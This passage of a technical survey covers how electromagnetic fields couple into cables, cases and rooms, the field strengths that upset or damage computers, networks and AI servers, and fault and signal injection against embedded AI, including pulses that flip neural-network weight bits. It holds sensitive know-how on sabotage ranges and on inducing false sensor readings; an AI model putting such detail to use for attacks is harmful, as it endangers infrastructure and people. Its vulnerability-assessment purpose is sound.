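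Radasky and Savage explain that frequencies around 1 GHz matter most in this field because many of the things people build are the right size to resonate at them. They put the important range at roughly 200 MHz to 5 GHz. By the formula, this corresponds to conductors between 75 and 3 centimetres long, which includes many cables, cases and circuit boards.

Above its resonance a wire becomes less effective, because the field pushes charge one way in some parts of it and the other way in others, and the contributions partly cancel. For a straight 1-metre cable, Radasky and Savage give an approximate effective coupling length, the number by which to multiply the field strength to get the voltage:

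effective length ≈ 0.36 × f^(−0.69) metres, with f in GHz

The formula holds from 300 MHz to 10 GHz and gives the voltage into a 100-ohm load for the worst angle of arrival. At 1 GHz the effective length is 36 centimetres, so a field of 100 V/m produces up to 36 V. At 10 GHz the effective length is about 7 centimetres, and the same field produces about 7 V.

Shorter wires are generally better, but a short wire at resonance can pick up more than a longer one that is off resonance. Savage and colleagues therefore reject the popular idea that equipment is safe if all its wires are shorter than some fixed length.

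### Slots, seams and cable holes

Energy enters a metal case through its openings, because solid metal blocks almost all of it. In aluminium at 1 GHz, the field falls by 63% with every 2.6 micrometres of depth, so practically nothing gets through a wall 1 millimetre thick.

A field outside a metal case drives currents over its surface. A slot across their path forces them to go around its ends, a voltage builds up between its edges, and the slot radiates into the case like an antenna. It is in effect a wire turned inside out, with metal where the wire has air and air where the wire has metal, and it too resonates when it is half a wavelength long. For a single thin slot shorter than that, engineers estimate the shielding effectiveness of the metal around it with a rule of thumb:

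shielding (dB) = 20·log(λ / 2L)

where λ is the wavelength and *L* the length of the slot. At 1 GHz the wavelength is 30 centimetres. A slot of 5 centimetres gives 20·log(30/10) = 20·log 3, or about 10 dB, so the metal cuts the field only to a third. The same slot gives about 30 dB at 100 MHz, and nothing at 3 GHz, where it is half a wavelength long.

The formula omits the slot's width because the current has to go around even a hairline crack. A panel with a screw every 5 centimetres can therefore leak like a row of 5-centimetre slots, although no gap is visible. Savage and colleagues warn that plates pressed or bolted together may have microscopic leaks along their seams. Seams at right angles to the surface current leak most.

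A cable that passes through a small hole in a metal case lets in much more of an attacker's signal than the hole alone would, because the cable guides the waves through. Some tunnels use a wire in the same way to restore AM radio reception, which cars otherwise lose because the tunnel is too narrow for such long waves to travel along it.

Metal around the cable helps only if it is continuous. Radasky and Savage (2010), in *High-Frequency Protection Concepts for the Electric Power Grid*, found a typical weakness in electrical substations, where installers ground the shields of control cables through wires at least 30 centimetres long. These wires work for lightning, which has most of its energy below 1 MHz. But because a wire resists rapid changes in current, the impedance of a 30-centimetre wire rises from about 2 ohms at 1 MHz to 200 ohms at 100 MHz. Much of a fast pulse therefore stays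 on the signal wires and continues into the building. Metal conduits have a similar weakness, because the currents on them leak in at the joints.

### Fields inside a metal box

The metal walls that shield a room, server rack or computer case also trap waves that get inside. The waves bounce between the walls and overlap. At certain frequencies the reflections reinforce one another, and the field grows until the power absorbed by the box and its contents, plus the power leaking back out, equals the power coming in. The box is then a resonant cavity, like the inside of a microwave oven. In a leaky box, the field at some points can exceed the field outside.

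The lowest resonance of an empty rectangular box with longest sides *a* and *b* is at

f = (c / 2) × √(1/a² + 1/b²)

The lowest resonance of a case measuring 70 by 45 by 9 centimetres, about the size of a server, is around 400 MHz. Larger boxes have many more resonances below a given frequency, approximately (8π/3) × V / λ³, where *V* is the volume and λ is the wavelength at that frequency. At 1 GHz, a rack of 1.2 cubic metres has about 370 and a room of 90 cubic metres has about 28,000. The room's resonances are so close together in frequency that many respond at once, and the pattern of strong and weak spots changes when somebody opens a door or moves a chair.

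Nobody can calculate the exact pattern of strong and weak fields in a working server room, so engineers calculate probabilities. In an ideal cavity with many overlapping waves, the power in the part of the field that points along a given wire exceeds *k* times its average in a fraction e^(−k) of places. About 5% of places get more than three times the average power, while 10% get less than about a tenth of it. Strong and weak spots can be as little as a quarter of a wavelength apart, or 7.5 centimetres at 1 GHz. Two identical servers in one rack may thus be in quite different fields, and an attacker outside cannot know which is in the stronger one.

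Liao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Signal Leakage into Power Generation Facilities*, note that signal levels in real buildings can also differ by more than 10 dB between positions a few feet apart. A single reading in a server room could therefore be badly misleading.

The average energy in each enclosure is easier to predict. An engineer can set the power entering each enclosure equal to the power it absorbs or leaks, then calculate how much energy passes from room to rack to case. Antonsen, Ott and Anlage (2020) explain in *Efficient Statistical Model for Predicting Electromagnetic Wave Distribution in Coupled Enclosures* that this method is fast but misses the fluctuations caused by interference between waves. They combined it with the Random Coupling Model, which predicts the fluctuations, and found good agreement with experiments on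 chains of linked metal cavities.

*Predicting the statistics of wave transport through chaotic cavities* (Gradoni, Yeh and colleagues, 2013) sets out the idea behind the Random Coupling Model. The statistics of the reflected waves are the same for all sufficiently irregular enclosures, so an engineer needs to know the details only of the places where energy enters and leaves. *A statistical model for the excitation of cavities through apertures* (Gradoni, Antonsen and colleagues, 2015) extends this to radiation that enters through an opening. The model gives a defender the probability that the voltage on a cable exceeds a given level, which is more useful than a single predicted value that may be wrong by a factor of three.

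### What ordinary walls stop

The most widely used figures for buildings are rules of thumb for the E1 pulse from US government guidance, the National Coordinating Center for Communications' *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019). The table compares them with Liao and colleagues' results for two real buildings, a power station and a building on the Oak Ridge National Laboratory campus in Tennessee. The figures for the Oak Ridge building come from the curve they fitted to their measurements.

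| Building | Frequency | Reduction in electric field | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | E1 pulse | 0 dB | rule of thumb |
| Masonry | E1 pulse | 5 dB | rule of thumb |
| Concrete, no windows | E1 pulse | 10 dB | rule of thumb |
| Metal siding, no windows | E1 pulse | 20 dB | rule of thumb |
| All metal, no windows | E1 pulse | 30 dB | rule of thumb |
| Power station, reinforced concrete | about 1 MHz | at least 50 dB on average | measured |
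| Power station, reinforced concrete | about 100 MHz | about 7 dB on average | measured |
| Campus building, drywall and concrete on a metal frame | 1 MHz | about 20 dB | fitted curve |
| Campus building, drywall and concrete on a metal frame | 100 MHz | about 4 dB | fitted curve |

Vermeer repeats the guidance's figure that a windowless building with metal siding would provide 20 dB of shielding, but omits the caution that this is a rule of thumb. The absence of windows also matters because, according to the guidance, windows can ruin the walls' shielding.

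Liao and colleagues measured the power station by comparing the strength of existing radio, television and mobile-phone signals indoors with their strength on the roof. This method is cheaper than setting up a transmitter but less accurate, and it works only at frequencies where someone is broadcasting. Even so, the drop from 50 dB to 7 dB is far too large to be explained by the method's inaccuracy. In single spots near 100 MHz, the reduction was only 2 dB in the control room and 1 dB in the generator room.

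The wavelength explains most of the drop. At 1 MHz the wavelength is 300 metres, and the mesh of steel bars in the concrete is far too fine for such a wave to pass easily, yet the magnetic field fell by only about 22 dB on average. At 100 MHz the wavelength is 3 metres, so a window 1.5 metres wide is a resonant slot. Liao and colleagues think the higher frequencies mostly entered through openings such as windows or bent around parts of the structure.

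A shielding figure for the E1 pulse therefore may not hold for microwaves. Although E1 lasts well under a microsecond, most of its energy is below about 20 MHz, far lower than microwave frequencies. If the weakest point of a metal wall is a 15-centimetre gap, the slot formula gives 20 dB of shielding at 100 MHz and none at 1 GHz. The wall could be correctly rated at 20 dB for the lower frequency and still give almost no protection against a microwave source aimed at the gap.

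Higher frequencies do not always get in more easily, though. Above 100 MHz, the power station's attenuation generally rose again, but stayed below its level at 1 MHz. In a tunnel under the soil, attenuation was higher at 100 MHz than at 1 MHz because damp ground absorbs short waves more strongly. The guidance's chart of building materials covers only 900 MHz. The only safe course is to measure a building's attenuation at the frequencies of concern.

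A wall also changes a pulse's shape. Liao and colleagues calculated that the E1 pulse inside most of the power station would be weaker, shorter and steeper than outside, because the concrete removes its slower parts. A single figure in decibels does not show this change, which matters because short wires and small slots respond best to the faster parts that remain.

### From the wall to the circuit trace

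If a 1 GHz field of 1,000 V/m reaches a building whose wall attenuates it by 10 dB, the field behind the wall is about 316 V/m, ignoring indoor reflections. A server case with a 5-centimetre slot reduces this to about 105 V/m. A 5-centimetre trace on the circuit board could then pick up at most about 5 V, and usually far less, since most traces run a fraction of a millimetre above a metal layer that carries the return current.

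A 1-metre cable behind the same server is still in the 316 V/m field. With an effective length of 36 centimetres, it could deliver up to 114 V to the server's socket, more than 20 times as much as the trace picks up. Adding the decibels of shielding from the wall and the case is therefore misleading, because the cable bypasses the case. In their assessment of control buildings, Radasky and Savage cite earlier tests at telephone exchanges in which indoor cables picked up as much as 10,000 V.

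The cable's advantage shrinks at higher frequencies. By 3 GHz its effective length has halved, while the 5-centimetre slot provides no shielding. The US guidance therefore treats cables as the main concern for the nuclear pulse, but warns that the parts of an attacker's signal above 1 GHz can go through most equipment cases.

Even 114 V at a socket doesn't necessarily make the server fail. Coupling determines how much energy arrives, but failure also depends on immunity, which is how much the equipment can withstand. Dawson describes a test in which a field of 5,000 V/m drove 5 amperes along the cables of a small office network. Data moved more slowly for a time, but the network's protocols handled the disruption and the system kept working. One likely reason is that the current was common-mode, flowing in the same direction in all the wires of a cable, whereas a network receiver responds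 to the difference between two wires.

Dawson also compares two sets of tests on personal computers of different generations. Newer complete computers withstood stronger fields than older ones, but newer bare motherboards failed in weaker fields than older ones. The two sets of tests used different waveforms, so they are not strictly comparable, but Dawson reports a plausible explanation. As processors became faster, manufacturers had to improve cases and board layouts to keep the computers' own radio emissions within legal limits. The improved cases also let in less energy from outside, which protected the newer electronics even though they were apparently easier to upset.

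## Upset and damage: what tests have found

A strong electromagnetic field may only make a computer's screen flicker, or it may permanently disable the computer. Engineers have exposed chips, computers and networks to such fields to find the field strength at which each effect begins. The thresholds they found differ by a factor of about a thousand, partly because they tested different hardware and partly because they defined failure differently.

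### Grades of effect

Sabath (2021), in *EMI Risk Management*, grades effects by how long they last and how badly they impair the system. Some effects end with the exposure or clear by themselves some time later. More serious effects last until somebody restarts the equipment, and permanent ones last until somebody replaces hardware or reloads software. The permanent grade is therefore slightly broader than damage, which is a physical change. Radasky and Savage describe an industrial controller that sometimes needed its program reloaded after a pulse, although its hardware was intact.

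Sabath's severity scale runs from interference that leaves the main task unaffected, through degraded performance and loss of the main function, to loss of the system.

A temporary fault can do more harm than a permanent one. Arduini, Lanzrath and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Smart Grid-enabled Protection Relays to IEMI*, tested a relay that disconnects substation equipment when the current gets too high. In some trials the relay shut down and recovered by itself, which would leave a substation unprotected for about a minute. A fault on a power line during that minute could destroy a transformer, whereas a desktop computer that restarts in a minute is only a nuisance. Radasky and Savage report that a 750-volt pulse permanently disabled a desktop computer's serial port, which would not affect an owner who never uses the port.

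Some effects go unnoticed. In another controller that Radasky and Savage describe, an output card became less and less accurate as the pulses grew stronger, and stopped working only at 1,000 volts. A computer can similarly produce a wrong result that the hardware does not report as an error, which is called silent data corruption. A test that looks only for crashes will miss it. Even when failures are visible, people may not suspect an attack. Sabath adds that engineers at the Dutch bank that a refused borrower attacked dealt with malfunctions and destroyed components for more than a month without suspecting an outside cause.

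### From a stray voltage to a wrong bit

Nearly every chip has diodes at its pins to protect it from static discharge. A diode conducts much better in one direction than in the other, so when a radio-frequency voltage reaches the pin, the diode clips one half of each cycle and leaves a steady voltage behind. Engineers call this effect rectification. For a weak signal of amplitude *V*, an ideal diode produces a shift of about

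ΔV = V² / 4V_T

where V_T, the thermal voltage, is about 0.026 volts at room temperature. An amplitude of 10 millivolts gives a shift of about 1 millivolt, and 20 millivolts gives about 4. Doubling a weak field therefore quadruples the shift. The shift lasts about as long as the burst, so a microwave burst whose individual oscillations are far too fast for the circuit turns into a slower pulse that the circuit can pass on.

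Rectification can shift an analogue circuit's operating point, the steady voltage it is designed to work around. Sabath notes that a converter between digital and analogue signals then delivers wrong data. Rectification can also upset power supplies. A typical supply compares its output with a reference and shuts down if the output is too high. Rodgers, Firestone and Granatstein, in *Susceptibility of Circuits and Systems to HPM Pulses*, fed microwaves into a working network switch. They attribute the resulting upsets to a rectified voltage at the comparison input, which had the same effect as an overvoltage. The supply shut down or gave a wrong voltage for 100 to 1,000 times as long as the pulse, which was enough to make the switch reboot without an error in any logic chip.

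Digital circuits tolerate small disturbances because one range of voltages counts as 0 and another as 1. In the 5-volt logic common in the 1980s, a chip sending a 1 was specified to output at least 2.4 volts, and the next chip read anything below 0.8 volts as a 0. A disturbance therefore had to pull the line down by 1.6 volts to turn the weakest valid 1 into a definite 0. A smaller disturbance could leave the voltage between the two ranges, where the outcome is unpredictable.

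The disturbance also has to last long enough. If its duration *t* is shorter than the chip's reaction time *t_r*, Sabath gives the voltage required as

U = U_static × t_r / t

where U_static is the voltage that would suffice if it lasted. A pulse a quarter as long as the reaction time would have to reach 6.4 volts in the example.

The effect of a disturbance also depends on its timing. A processor samples its lines at the ticks of a clock, so a disturbance that begins and ends between ticks may do nothing, while one that delays a signal past its tick produces a wrong bit. Deliberate fault injection relies on precise timing for this reason. A field can also shift the ground voltage, against which a chip measures all its signals, so that the chip misreads a correct signal.

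### How chips burn out

Latch-up can turn a brief voltage spike into a lasting short circuit. The silicon layers in a CMOS chip, the type used for nearly all processors, form an unintended switch between the power supply and ground. A spike at an input can turn this switch on, and it stays on until the power goes off. The supply then drives a large current through the chip, which according to Sabath almost always destroys it. Cutting the power soon enough may save the chip, so latch-up can cause either upset or damage. Modern chips have layouts that suppress latch-up at the inputs.

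High voltage can also cause a spark between two conductors, called flashover, and the resulting current burns components. Herlemann (2005) reports that, under simulated nuclear pulses, flashover destroyed diodes and transistors first. Fields about 50% stronger melted wiring on the chip, and still stronger pulses destroyed the bond wires, which connect the chip to its package.

Melting takes heat, so the power that destroys a component depends on how long the pulse lasts. Sabath distinguishes three ranges of pulse length *t*:

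- For very short pulses, the heat has no time to escape. Destruction takes a fixed amount of energy, and the power required is proportional to 1/t.
- For longer pulses, some heat spreads into the surrounding material, and the power required is proportional to 1/√t.
- For very long pulses, heat escapes as fast as it arrives, and the power required is constant.

For very short pulses, cutting the length to a tenth means that ten times the power, and so about 3.2 times the field, is needed to do the same damage. A longer microwave burst may therefore melt a component when an ultra-wideband pulse with a much higher peak does not. *Standards, Methods and Issues of Destructive High-Power Microwave Testing* warns that bursts of pulses can have cumulative effects that eventually break a component.

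Upset generally takes a weaker field than damage because the disturbance only has to change a signal, and the computer's own circuits then propagate the error. Radasky and Savage put upset at a few volts in a critical circuit and permanent damage at some tens of volts. Since the voltage on a wire is roughly proportional to the field, damage should take about ten times the field. Measured ratios range from about 2 for some pulses to 30 for a car exposed to microwaves. The ratio can be small partly because, after a breakdown, the equipment's own power supply may deliver far more energy than the pulse did. Radasky and Savage also found that damage sometimes occurred without any upset at lower levels, so operators cannot rely on upset as a warning.

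### Failure as a probability

A computer may survive one pulse and crash at the next identical one, depending on what its circuits are doing at that instant. In *Susceptibility of personal computer systems to electromagnetic pulses with double exponential character*, Camp and Garbe (2004) therefore measured a failure rate, the number of crashes divided by the number of pulses. The rate was 0 at low fields and rose steadily to 1 at high fields. They defined the threshold as the field at which the rate reaches 5% of its maximum.

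Camp, Gerth and colleagues (2004), in *Predicting the breakdown behavior of microcontrollers under EMP/UWB impact*, described such results with a Weibull distribution, a curve that engineers often use for the failure of materials and machines. In its simplest form, the probability of failure at field strength *E* is

P(E) = 1 − e^(−(E/E₀)^k)

where E₀ is the field at which 63% of pulses cause a failure, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. Take an imaginary computer with E₀ = 2,500 V/m and k = 6. It fails at about 5% of pulses at 1,500 V/m, 23% at 2,000 V/m and 95% at 3,000 V/m. Calling 1,500 V/m its threshold is reasonable, but even there an owner of 10,000 such computers should expect a single pulse to crash about 500 of them.

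Repeated pulses would raise the odds of failure further if each were an independent trial. At 1,000 V/m the imaginary computer fails at only 0.4% of pulses, but a hundred pulses would cause a failure about a third of the time. Tests don't always show this increase. In a motherboard test that Radasky and Savage cite, the repetition rate made little difference. *Susceptibility of IT Devices to HPM Pulse* (Przesmycki and Wnuk, 2018) reports identical results from one pulse and from ten. Perhaps the outcomes in these tests depended mostly on things that stay the same from pulse to pulse, such as cable position, and less on timing.

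### Measured thresholds

Most publicly available results come from tests on desktop computers of the 1980s to the 2000s and are now dated. Much of the work was done in Germany. Camp, Garbe and Nitsch (2001), in *UWB and EMP susceptibility of modern electronics*, exposed microcontrollers and processor boards to pulses of up to 50,000 V/m that rose in as little as a tenth of a nanosecond. Nitsch, Camp and colleagues (2004), in *Susceptibility of some electronic equipment to HPEM threats*, extended the tests to equipment ranging from single chips to computer networks, compared pulses with microwaves, and opened destroyed chips to examine the damage. Radasky and Savage report that faster pulses caused upset at lower peak fields in the German motherboard tests.

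Camp and Garbe's study of personal computers is the most fully documented. They took 12 systems, from one with an Intel 8088 processor to a 500 MHz Pentium III, and reduced each to a motherboard, processor, memory and battery supply, with no case or outside wiring. The boards ran a simple operating system inside a waveguide, a metal structure that produces a known field, while lights on a monitoring card showed whether the boards were still working. Three of the systems stopped working at thresholds between about 1,500 and 3,000 V/m. The program running and the amount of memory made almost no difference.

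In tests of complete computers, which have cases and cables, the result depends on the direction the field comes from. Hoad, Carter and colleagues (2004), in *Trends in EM susceptibility of IT equipment*, used a reverberation chamber, a metal room in which a moving paddle stirs the reflections so that the field reaches the computer from all sides. They examined how immunity varied with a computer's specification, build quality and production batch. Two computers of the same model may therefore differ in immunity.

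The table gives the main figures for radiated fields. They are onset levels unless it states otherwise.

| Equipment | Exposure | Upset | Damage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older desktop computers | narrowband | about 30 V/m | – | Radasky and Savage |
| Newer desktop computers, before 2010 | narrowband, 400 MHz | about 300 V/m | – | Radasky and Savage |
| Three bare computer boards, 1990s or earlier | ultra-wideband pulse | 1,500–3,000 V/m | – | Camp and Garbe |
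| Computer-sized equipment | ultra-wideband pulse | about 2,000 V/m | about 5,000 V/m | Radasky |
| Cars | narrowband, above 1 GHz | 500 V/m (engine stops) | 15,000–24,000 V/m | Radasky and Savage |
| Eight notebooks, 2015–16 | mesoband pulse | no failures at 10,000 V/m, about half of exposures at 30,000 V/m | counted together with upset | Przesmycki and Wnuk |

Computers withstand much higher peak fields from ultra-wideband pulses than from narrowband microwaves, as one would expect, because these pulses put little energy at any one frequency. The figures also suggest that Giri's rough thresholds of 100 V/m for upset and 1,000 V/m for permanent damage are too low for most complete computers.

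Przesmycki and Wnuk exposed each notebook to a suitcase-sized source five times at each field level. None of the 40 exposures at 10,000 V/m caused a failure, while 21 did at 30,000 V/m, 29 at 60,000 V/m and all 40 at 80,000 V/m. The team checked each device after the exposure, so a brief upset that cleared by itself could have gone unrecorded. The paper gives the notebooks' immunity level as 180,000 V/m, which is misleading because every exposure at 80,000 V/m caused a failure. The two Wi-Fi routers in the same study failed in nine of ten exposures at 10,000 V/m, the lowest level. Two TEMPEST computers, which are designed to limit their own emissions, had no failures up to 80,000 V/m, presumably because the same shielding also keeps energy out.

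Sabath's survey reports similar results for damage, but at higher field strengths. It found that ultra-wideband pulses physically damage personal computers at 10,000 to 100,000 V/m, compared with Radasky's figure of about 5,000 V/m. It has no data on damage to personal computers from high-power microwaves. The lower figure is safer for planning, but neither is precise.

Sweden's defence authorities ran microwave trials for more than a decade on military equipment and on civilian cars, computers and security systems. Bäckström and Lövstrand (2004), in *Susceptibility of electronic systems to high-power microwaves*, conclude from these trials that sabotage is possible from up to about a kilometre away. This is plausible for upset, since by the range formula a 1 GW beam produces a peak of 300 V/m at roughly 800 metres in the open, and newer desktop computers fail at about that level. To produce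 the 15,000 V/m that damaged a car, the same source would have to be within about 16 metres.

Bäckström and Lövstrand also warn that high-level tests usually cover only a small fraction of the possible frequencies and angles. Arduini and colleagues' relay shows how much this can matter. It had no failures in a waveguide that exposed the whole set-up, but many when an antenna pointed directly at it from 1 metre away. When the antenna pointed at the middle of the set-up instead, the relay failed less often at 1 metre than at 2 metres. Anyone who had run only the waveguide test would have called the relay immune. (The paper gives its field strengths in arbitrary units for reasons of company confidentiality, so they cannot go in the table.)

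In Radasky and Savage's summary of tests that inject pulses into cables, fast pulses cause serious malfunctions from about 2,000 volts and damage from about 4,000. Slower pulses, which last long enough to deliver more heat, have caused damage at 500 volts. Thresholds varied more between sockets on one computer than between these averages. The serial port failed permanently at 750 volts, the network connections crashed at 4,500 to 5,000 volts but worked again after a restart, and the telephone modem survived 8,000 volts.

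### Networks

A network can fail at fields that its computers would withstand separately, because its cables collect energy and its machines depend on one another. Radasky reports tests by Hoad and colleagues in which weaker fields upset computers when they were connected to a network. Radasky and Savage describe cable tests in which a pulse of 2,000 to 2,500 volts into one port of an eight-port Ethernet switch stopped all eight ports until someone cycled the power.

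Even without a crash, interference can slow a network down. When a disturbance corrupts a packet, the receiver discards it and the sender usually transmits it again, so occasional errors only cause delays. As errors become more frequent, repeat transmissions take up more of the capacity, until useful traffic stops. Jeffrey, Gilmore and LoVetri studied interference designed to defeat Ethernet's handling of errors. According to Radasky, they could disrupt a channel completely with relatively weak fields.

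German defence researchers measured these effects by exposing servers and small networks to microwaves during file transfers. In one trial that Sabath presents, a server's traffic became irregular and then recovered without help. In another, the transfer stopped and did not resume by itself. The traffic scale ends at 1.4 megabytes per second, which suggests a network of about 10 megabits per second. Links between AI servers now run tens of thousands of times faster, so the results show the kinds of failure to expect but not the thresholds for current equipment.

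Pouhè (2015, *Susceptibility of generic IT-networks*) exposed networks with several types and lengths of cable to repeated ultra-wideband pulses. Keyboards, mice, monitors and switches malfunctioned, and some computers crashed. Unlike in the motherboard and notebook tests, more frequent pulses made failure more likely. This makes sense for a network, because each pulse is another chance to corrupt a packet.

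### Are newer computers easier to upset?

Radasky reported in a 2012 article that newer desktop computers withstood about 300 V/m, ten times the 30 V/m at which earlier ones had malfunctioned. Engineers nevertheless often state as fact that newer electronics are more vulnerable. Radasky himself argues in IEEE's *Fear of Frying* that older machines were less sensitive because they worked at higher voltages and lower frequencies.

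The physical argument that lower-voltage chips are easier to upset is sound but incomplete. A disturbance of 1.6 volts was just enough to flip a bit in old 5-volt logic, and a processor that runs on 1 volt has a much smaller margin. Rodgers and colleagues add that the permissible deviation in the supply voltage has shrunk too, which they consider a serious weakness because rectification can disturb the supply's regulation.

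The best experimental evidence that newer processors are easier to upset comes from Camp and Garbe's tests of 12 boards. The field needed for upset fell considerably from the 8088 to the Pentium III. They attribute the decline to faster clocks, more transistors and smaller structures, but all three changed together, so the tests cannot show which mattered. Extending the trend to current AI accelerators would be guesswork, because the newest processor tested had 28 million transistors and a current accelerator has more than a hundred billion.

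The same experiments also provide evidence against the claim, at least for damage. When Camp and Garbe applied stronger pulses, the motherboards failed at about one-twentieth of the field that destroyed processors and memory, although the processor had by far the smallest structures. This is probably because the tracks on a motherboard are much longer than the wires inside a chip and pick up more voltage. Whether a computer survives may depend more on its board and connectors than on the size of its transistors.

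Manufacturers have also improved the parts around the chip. Dawson's comparison of whole computers and bare motherboards suggested that better cases can more than make up for more sensitive electronics. Since 1996 European law has required most electronic products to meet immunity requirements as well as emission limits, which gave manufacturers another reason to improve boards and sockets. Radasky and Savage note that most standard tests that apply pulses to cables go up to 2,000 volts. The Ethernet switch failed at or just above that level, as one would expect if it had been designed only to pass the test.

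The protective diodes at a chip's pins divert voltages that might otherwise break it down, which reduces damage, but they also rectify microwaves, which can cause upset. Newer chips could therefore be harder to damage but easier to upset.

The claim is well supported for the upset of bare boards up to about 2000, but narrowband tests of complete computers from the following decade suggest the opposite. A computer's age is therefore a poor guide to its immunity unless its case, cables and protective parts are also known.

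### AI servers

None of these tests covers a current AI server, an AI accelerator or the fast switches that connect them. The newest complete computers tested are the notebooks from 2015 and 2016. More recent work covers other equipment, such as Arduini and colleagues' relay, or a single function. For example, *Electromagnetic Susceptibility Analysis of Basic Communication Functions in Network System* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines how interference picked up by cables disrupts Ethernet. Companies or armed forces may have tested AI servers privately. Przesmycki and Wnuk say that manufacturers are reluctant to let anyone publish data from such tests of their products.

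The older figures could overstate or understate how vulnerable an AI server is. An AI server has a metal chassis and memory that corrects some errors, and many of its longer links are optical fibres, which don't pick up radio waves. But it also has large air openings, short copper cables that carry data at very high rates, and many voltage regulators that hold their outputs within narrow limits. Results from a Pentium III board aren't enough to determine whether these differences make an AI server more or less vulnerable overall.

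A useful test would expose several complete servers, cabled as in a working rack, while they ran a computation with a known answer. Checking their output against that answer would catch silent data corruption as well as crashes. Until someone publishes such a test, 300 to 500 V/m, the range at which narrowband fields upset ordinary computers in tests before 2010, is a reasonable starting assumption for an exposed server. It is not a proven safe limit, especially since networked computers failed at lower fields than single ones.

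## Faults and false signals in embedded AI

By the range formula, a 3-watt transmitter with an antenna that radiates equally in all directions produces about 190 V/m at 5 centimetres, slightly more than a 1-gigawatt beam produces at 1 kilometre. The formula is only a rough guide so close to an antenna. Someone who can walk up to a delivery robot, a parked car or a security camera therefore doesn't need a high-power weapon to expose it to a strong field.

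A weak, well-aimed field can change one of a computer's inputs while leaving the computer running. The AI then processes the false data correctly and acts on it, so a robot hand crushes what it is holding, or a camera system overlooks a person. A strong field usually can't do this because it tends to crash the computer, which people notice and which designers may have planned for, since many robots stop when their controller stops responding. Attackers can also buy the same model of robot and experiment on it at home, which they can hardly do with a data centre.

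### How a field becomes a false number

In their survey, Jiang and colleagues describe all these attacks with one model. At its centre is the sampler, a circuit that turns a continuously varying voltage into numbers or bits at set moments. The analogue-to-digital converter behind a temperature sensor is a sampler. So is the input of a digital link, which reads a voltage as 0 or 1, and so is a flip-flop, the one-bit storage cell inside a processor. Each sample depends on three inputs:

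sample = S(V, C, R)

The sampler reads the signal V at times set by the clock C and compares it with the reference voltage R. An attacker has to change at least one of these.

The attack has two stages. In the coupling stage, energy from the attacker's antenna adds a false voltage to the true one:

V = V_true + T(V_adv)

V_adv is the signal the attacker transmits, and T describes how it changes on the way, including the effects of distance, angle and casing. A grounded metal case makes T small, while a plastic one hardly reduces it. In the second stage, which Jiang and colleagues call sample manipulation, the false voltage produces a false sample, which moves the device's software into a state it would not otherwise have entered.

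Suppose an 8-bit converter divides the range from 0 to 2 volts into 256 steps. A true signal of 1 volt gives a reading of 128. If a field adds half a volt to the signal, the reading becomes 192. If the field instead pulls the 2-volt reference down to 1.5 volts, the same true signal reads as 171. A disturbed clock makes the converter read at the wrong moment, which causes an error if the signal is changing quickly.

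The model shows that fault injection and signal injection are closely related, although separate groups of researchers developed them. Fault injection mostly disturbs the clocking of flip-flops inside a processor, and signal injection mostly adds to the signal at a sensor or a digital link. Only a few recent studies have tried the reverse. Flip-flops are far more common than sensor inputs, yet more of the surveyed attacks target sensor inputs and links. Jiang and colleagues think this is because a processor takes billions of samples a second and a sensor takes only thousands or millions, so attacks on the sensor are much easier to time.

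### Why disruption is easier than control

To disrupt a device, an attacker only has to make a sample wrong. In the 8-bit example, 255 of the 256 possible readings are wrong, and any that is far enough from the true value will disrupt the device. According to Jiang and colleagues, a continuous tone is often sufficient, and the attacker doesn't need to know when the device takes its samples.

To control what a sensor reports, an attacker must induce a particular value, sometimes at a particular moment. Injecting false speech into a microphone requires the right sequence of samples, but the attacker can start at any time. Raising a thermometer's reading from 70 to 80 degrees requires a precise amplitude. Creating a false touch at a chosen spot on a touchscreen requires precise timing, because the screen checks its lines one after another.

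An attacker outside the device can't see its clock or voltages. A sensitive receiver may reveal the timing from the device's own faint emissions, but usually only from close by. Jiang and colleagues found that almost all controlling attacks assume the attacker can watch the sampler's output while adjusting the signal's amplitude. That is easy in a laboratory, where a cable connects the target to the researcher's computer. On a street, the attacker would have to guess from the robot's behaviour, and T changes as the attacker moves towards or away from the robot.

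An attacker can cause harm by disrupting a system without controlling it. A warehouse robot that loses a sensor can stop safely, but a drone in flight can't. How much control an attacker has is therefore a better measure of skill than of likely damage.

### Faults inside a chip

In fault injection, the attacker holds a small coil close to a chip and sends a brief pulse of current through it. The pulse creates a changing magnetic field. In any loop of wiring on the chip, the induced voltage depends on how fast the magnetic flux Φ through the loop changes:

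voltage = −dΦ/dt

Loops on a chip are tiny, so the coil has to be very near and the pulse very short.

A flip-flop stores a wrong bit if the induced voltage pushes its input across the boundary between 0 and 1 when the clock ticks. The pulse may also briefly lower the chip's supply voltage, which slows the logic so that the correct value arrives too late.

The effect of a wrong bit depends on what the bit was for. A wrong bit in a stored weight, one of the numbers that a neural network learns in training, stays wrong until something rewrites the memory. A wrong bit in an instruction on its way to the processor changes the instruction, often into one that does nothing useful, so the processor in effect skips a step. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) credits Gaine and colleagues with the first demonstration of such skips in a real neural network, a small image classifier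 on a microcontroller. One skipped instruction could change the network's answer, and some faults had lasting effects. In another earlier experiment, Goswami and colleagues aimed pulses at a small device while it loaded its weights. Lightweight networks lost up to 40% of their accuracy, and larger ones lost less.

Breier and colleagues tested whether the way a network stores its weights affects the damage. They took four image classifiers, stored each in four number formats, and loaded the weights in pieces into a 4-megabyte memory chip. After a single pulse, they read the weights back and ran the network on a separate, undisturbed graphics processor. The pulse changed about 6 to 8% of the bits in every format. Networks with floating-point weights lost almost all their accuracy, but the best 8-bit integer network, a large classifier called VGG-11, still put the right label first for about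 70% of images, roughly as many as before the pulse.

The difference comes from the exponent. A 32-bit floating-point number has the value

±1.m × 2^(e − 127)

where *m* holds the digits and *e* is an 8-bit exponent. A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 126. If the exponent's highest bit flips, it becomes 254 and the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which swamps everything the network adds to it. In an 8-bit integer, the worst single flip moves the weight by half its range. Breier and colleagues saw exactly this kind of explosion: weights that had all been between about −1 and 1 then reached 10³⁸. More than 1% of the 32-bit weights also turned into the code for "not a number", which spreads to every sum that includes it.

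Using integers is thus an easy partial defence, and many small devices already do so to save memory and power. Error-correcting memory would be of limited help, because the usual kind repairs only one wrong bit in a 64-bit word, and at an error rate of 6% the average word has about four wrong bits.

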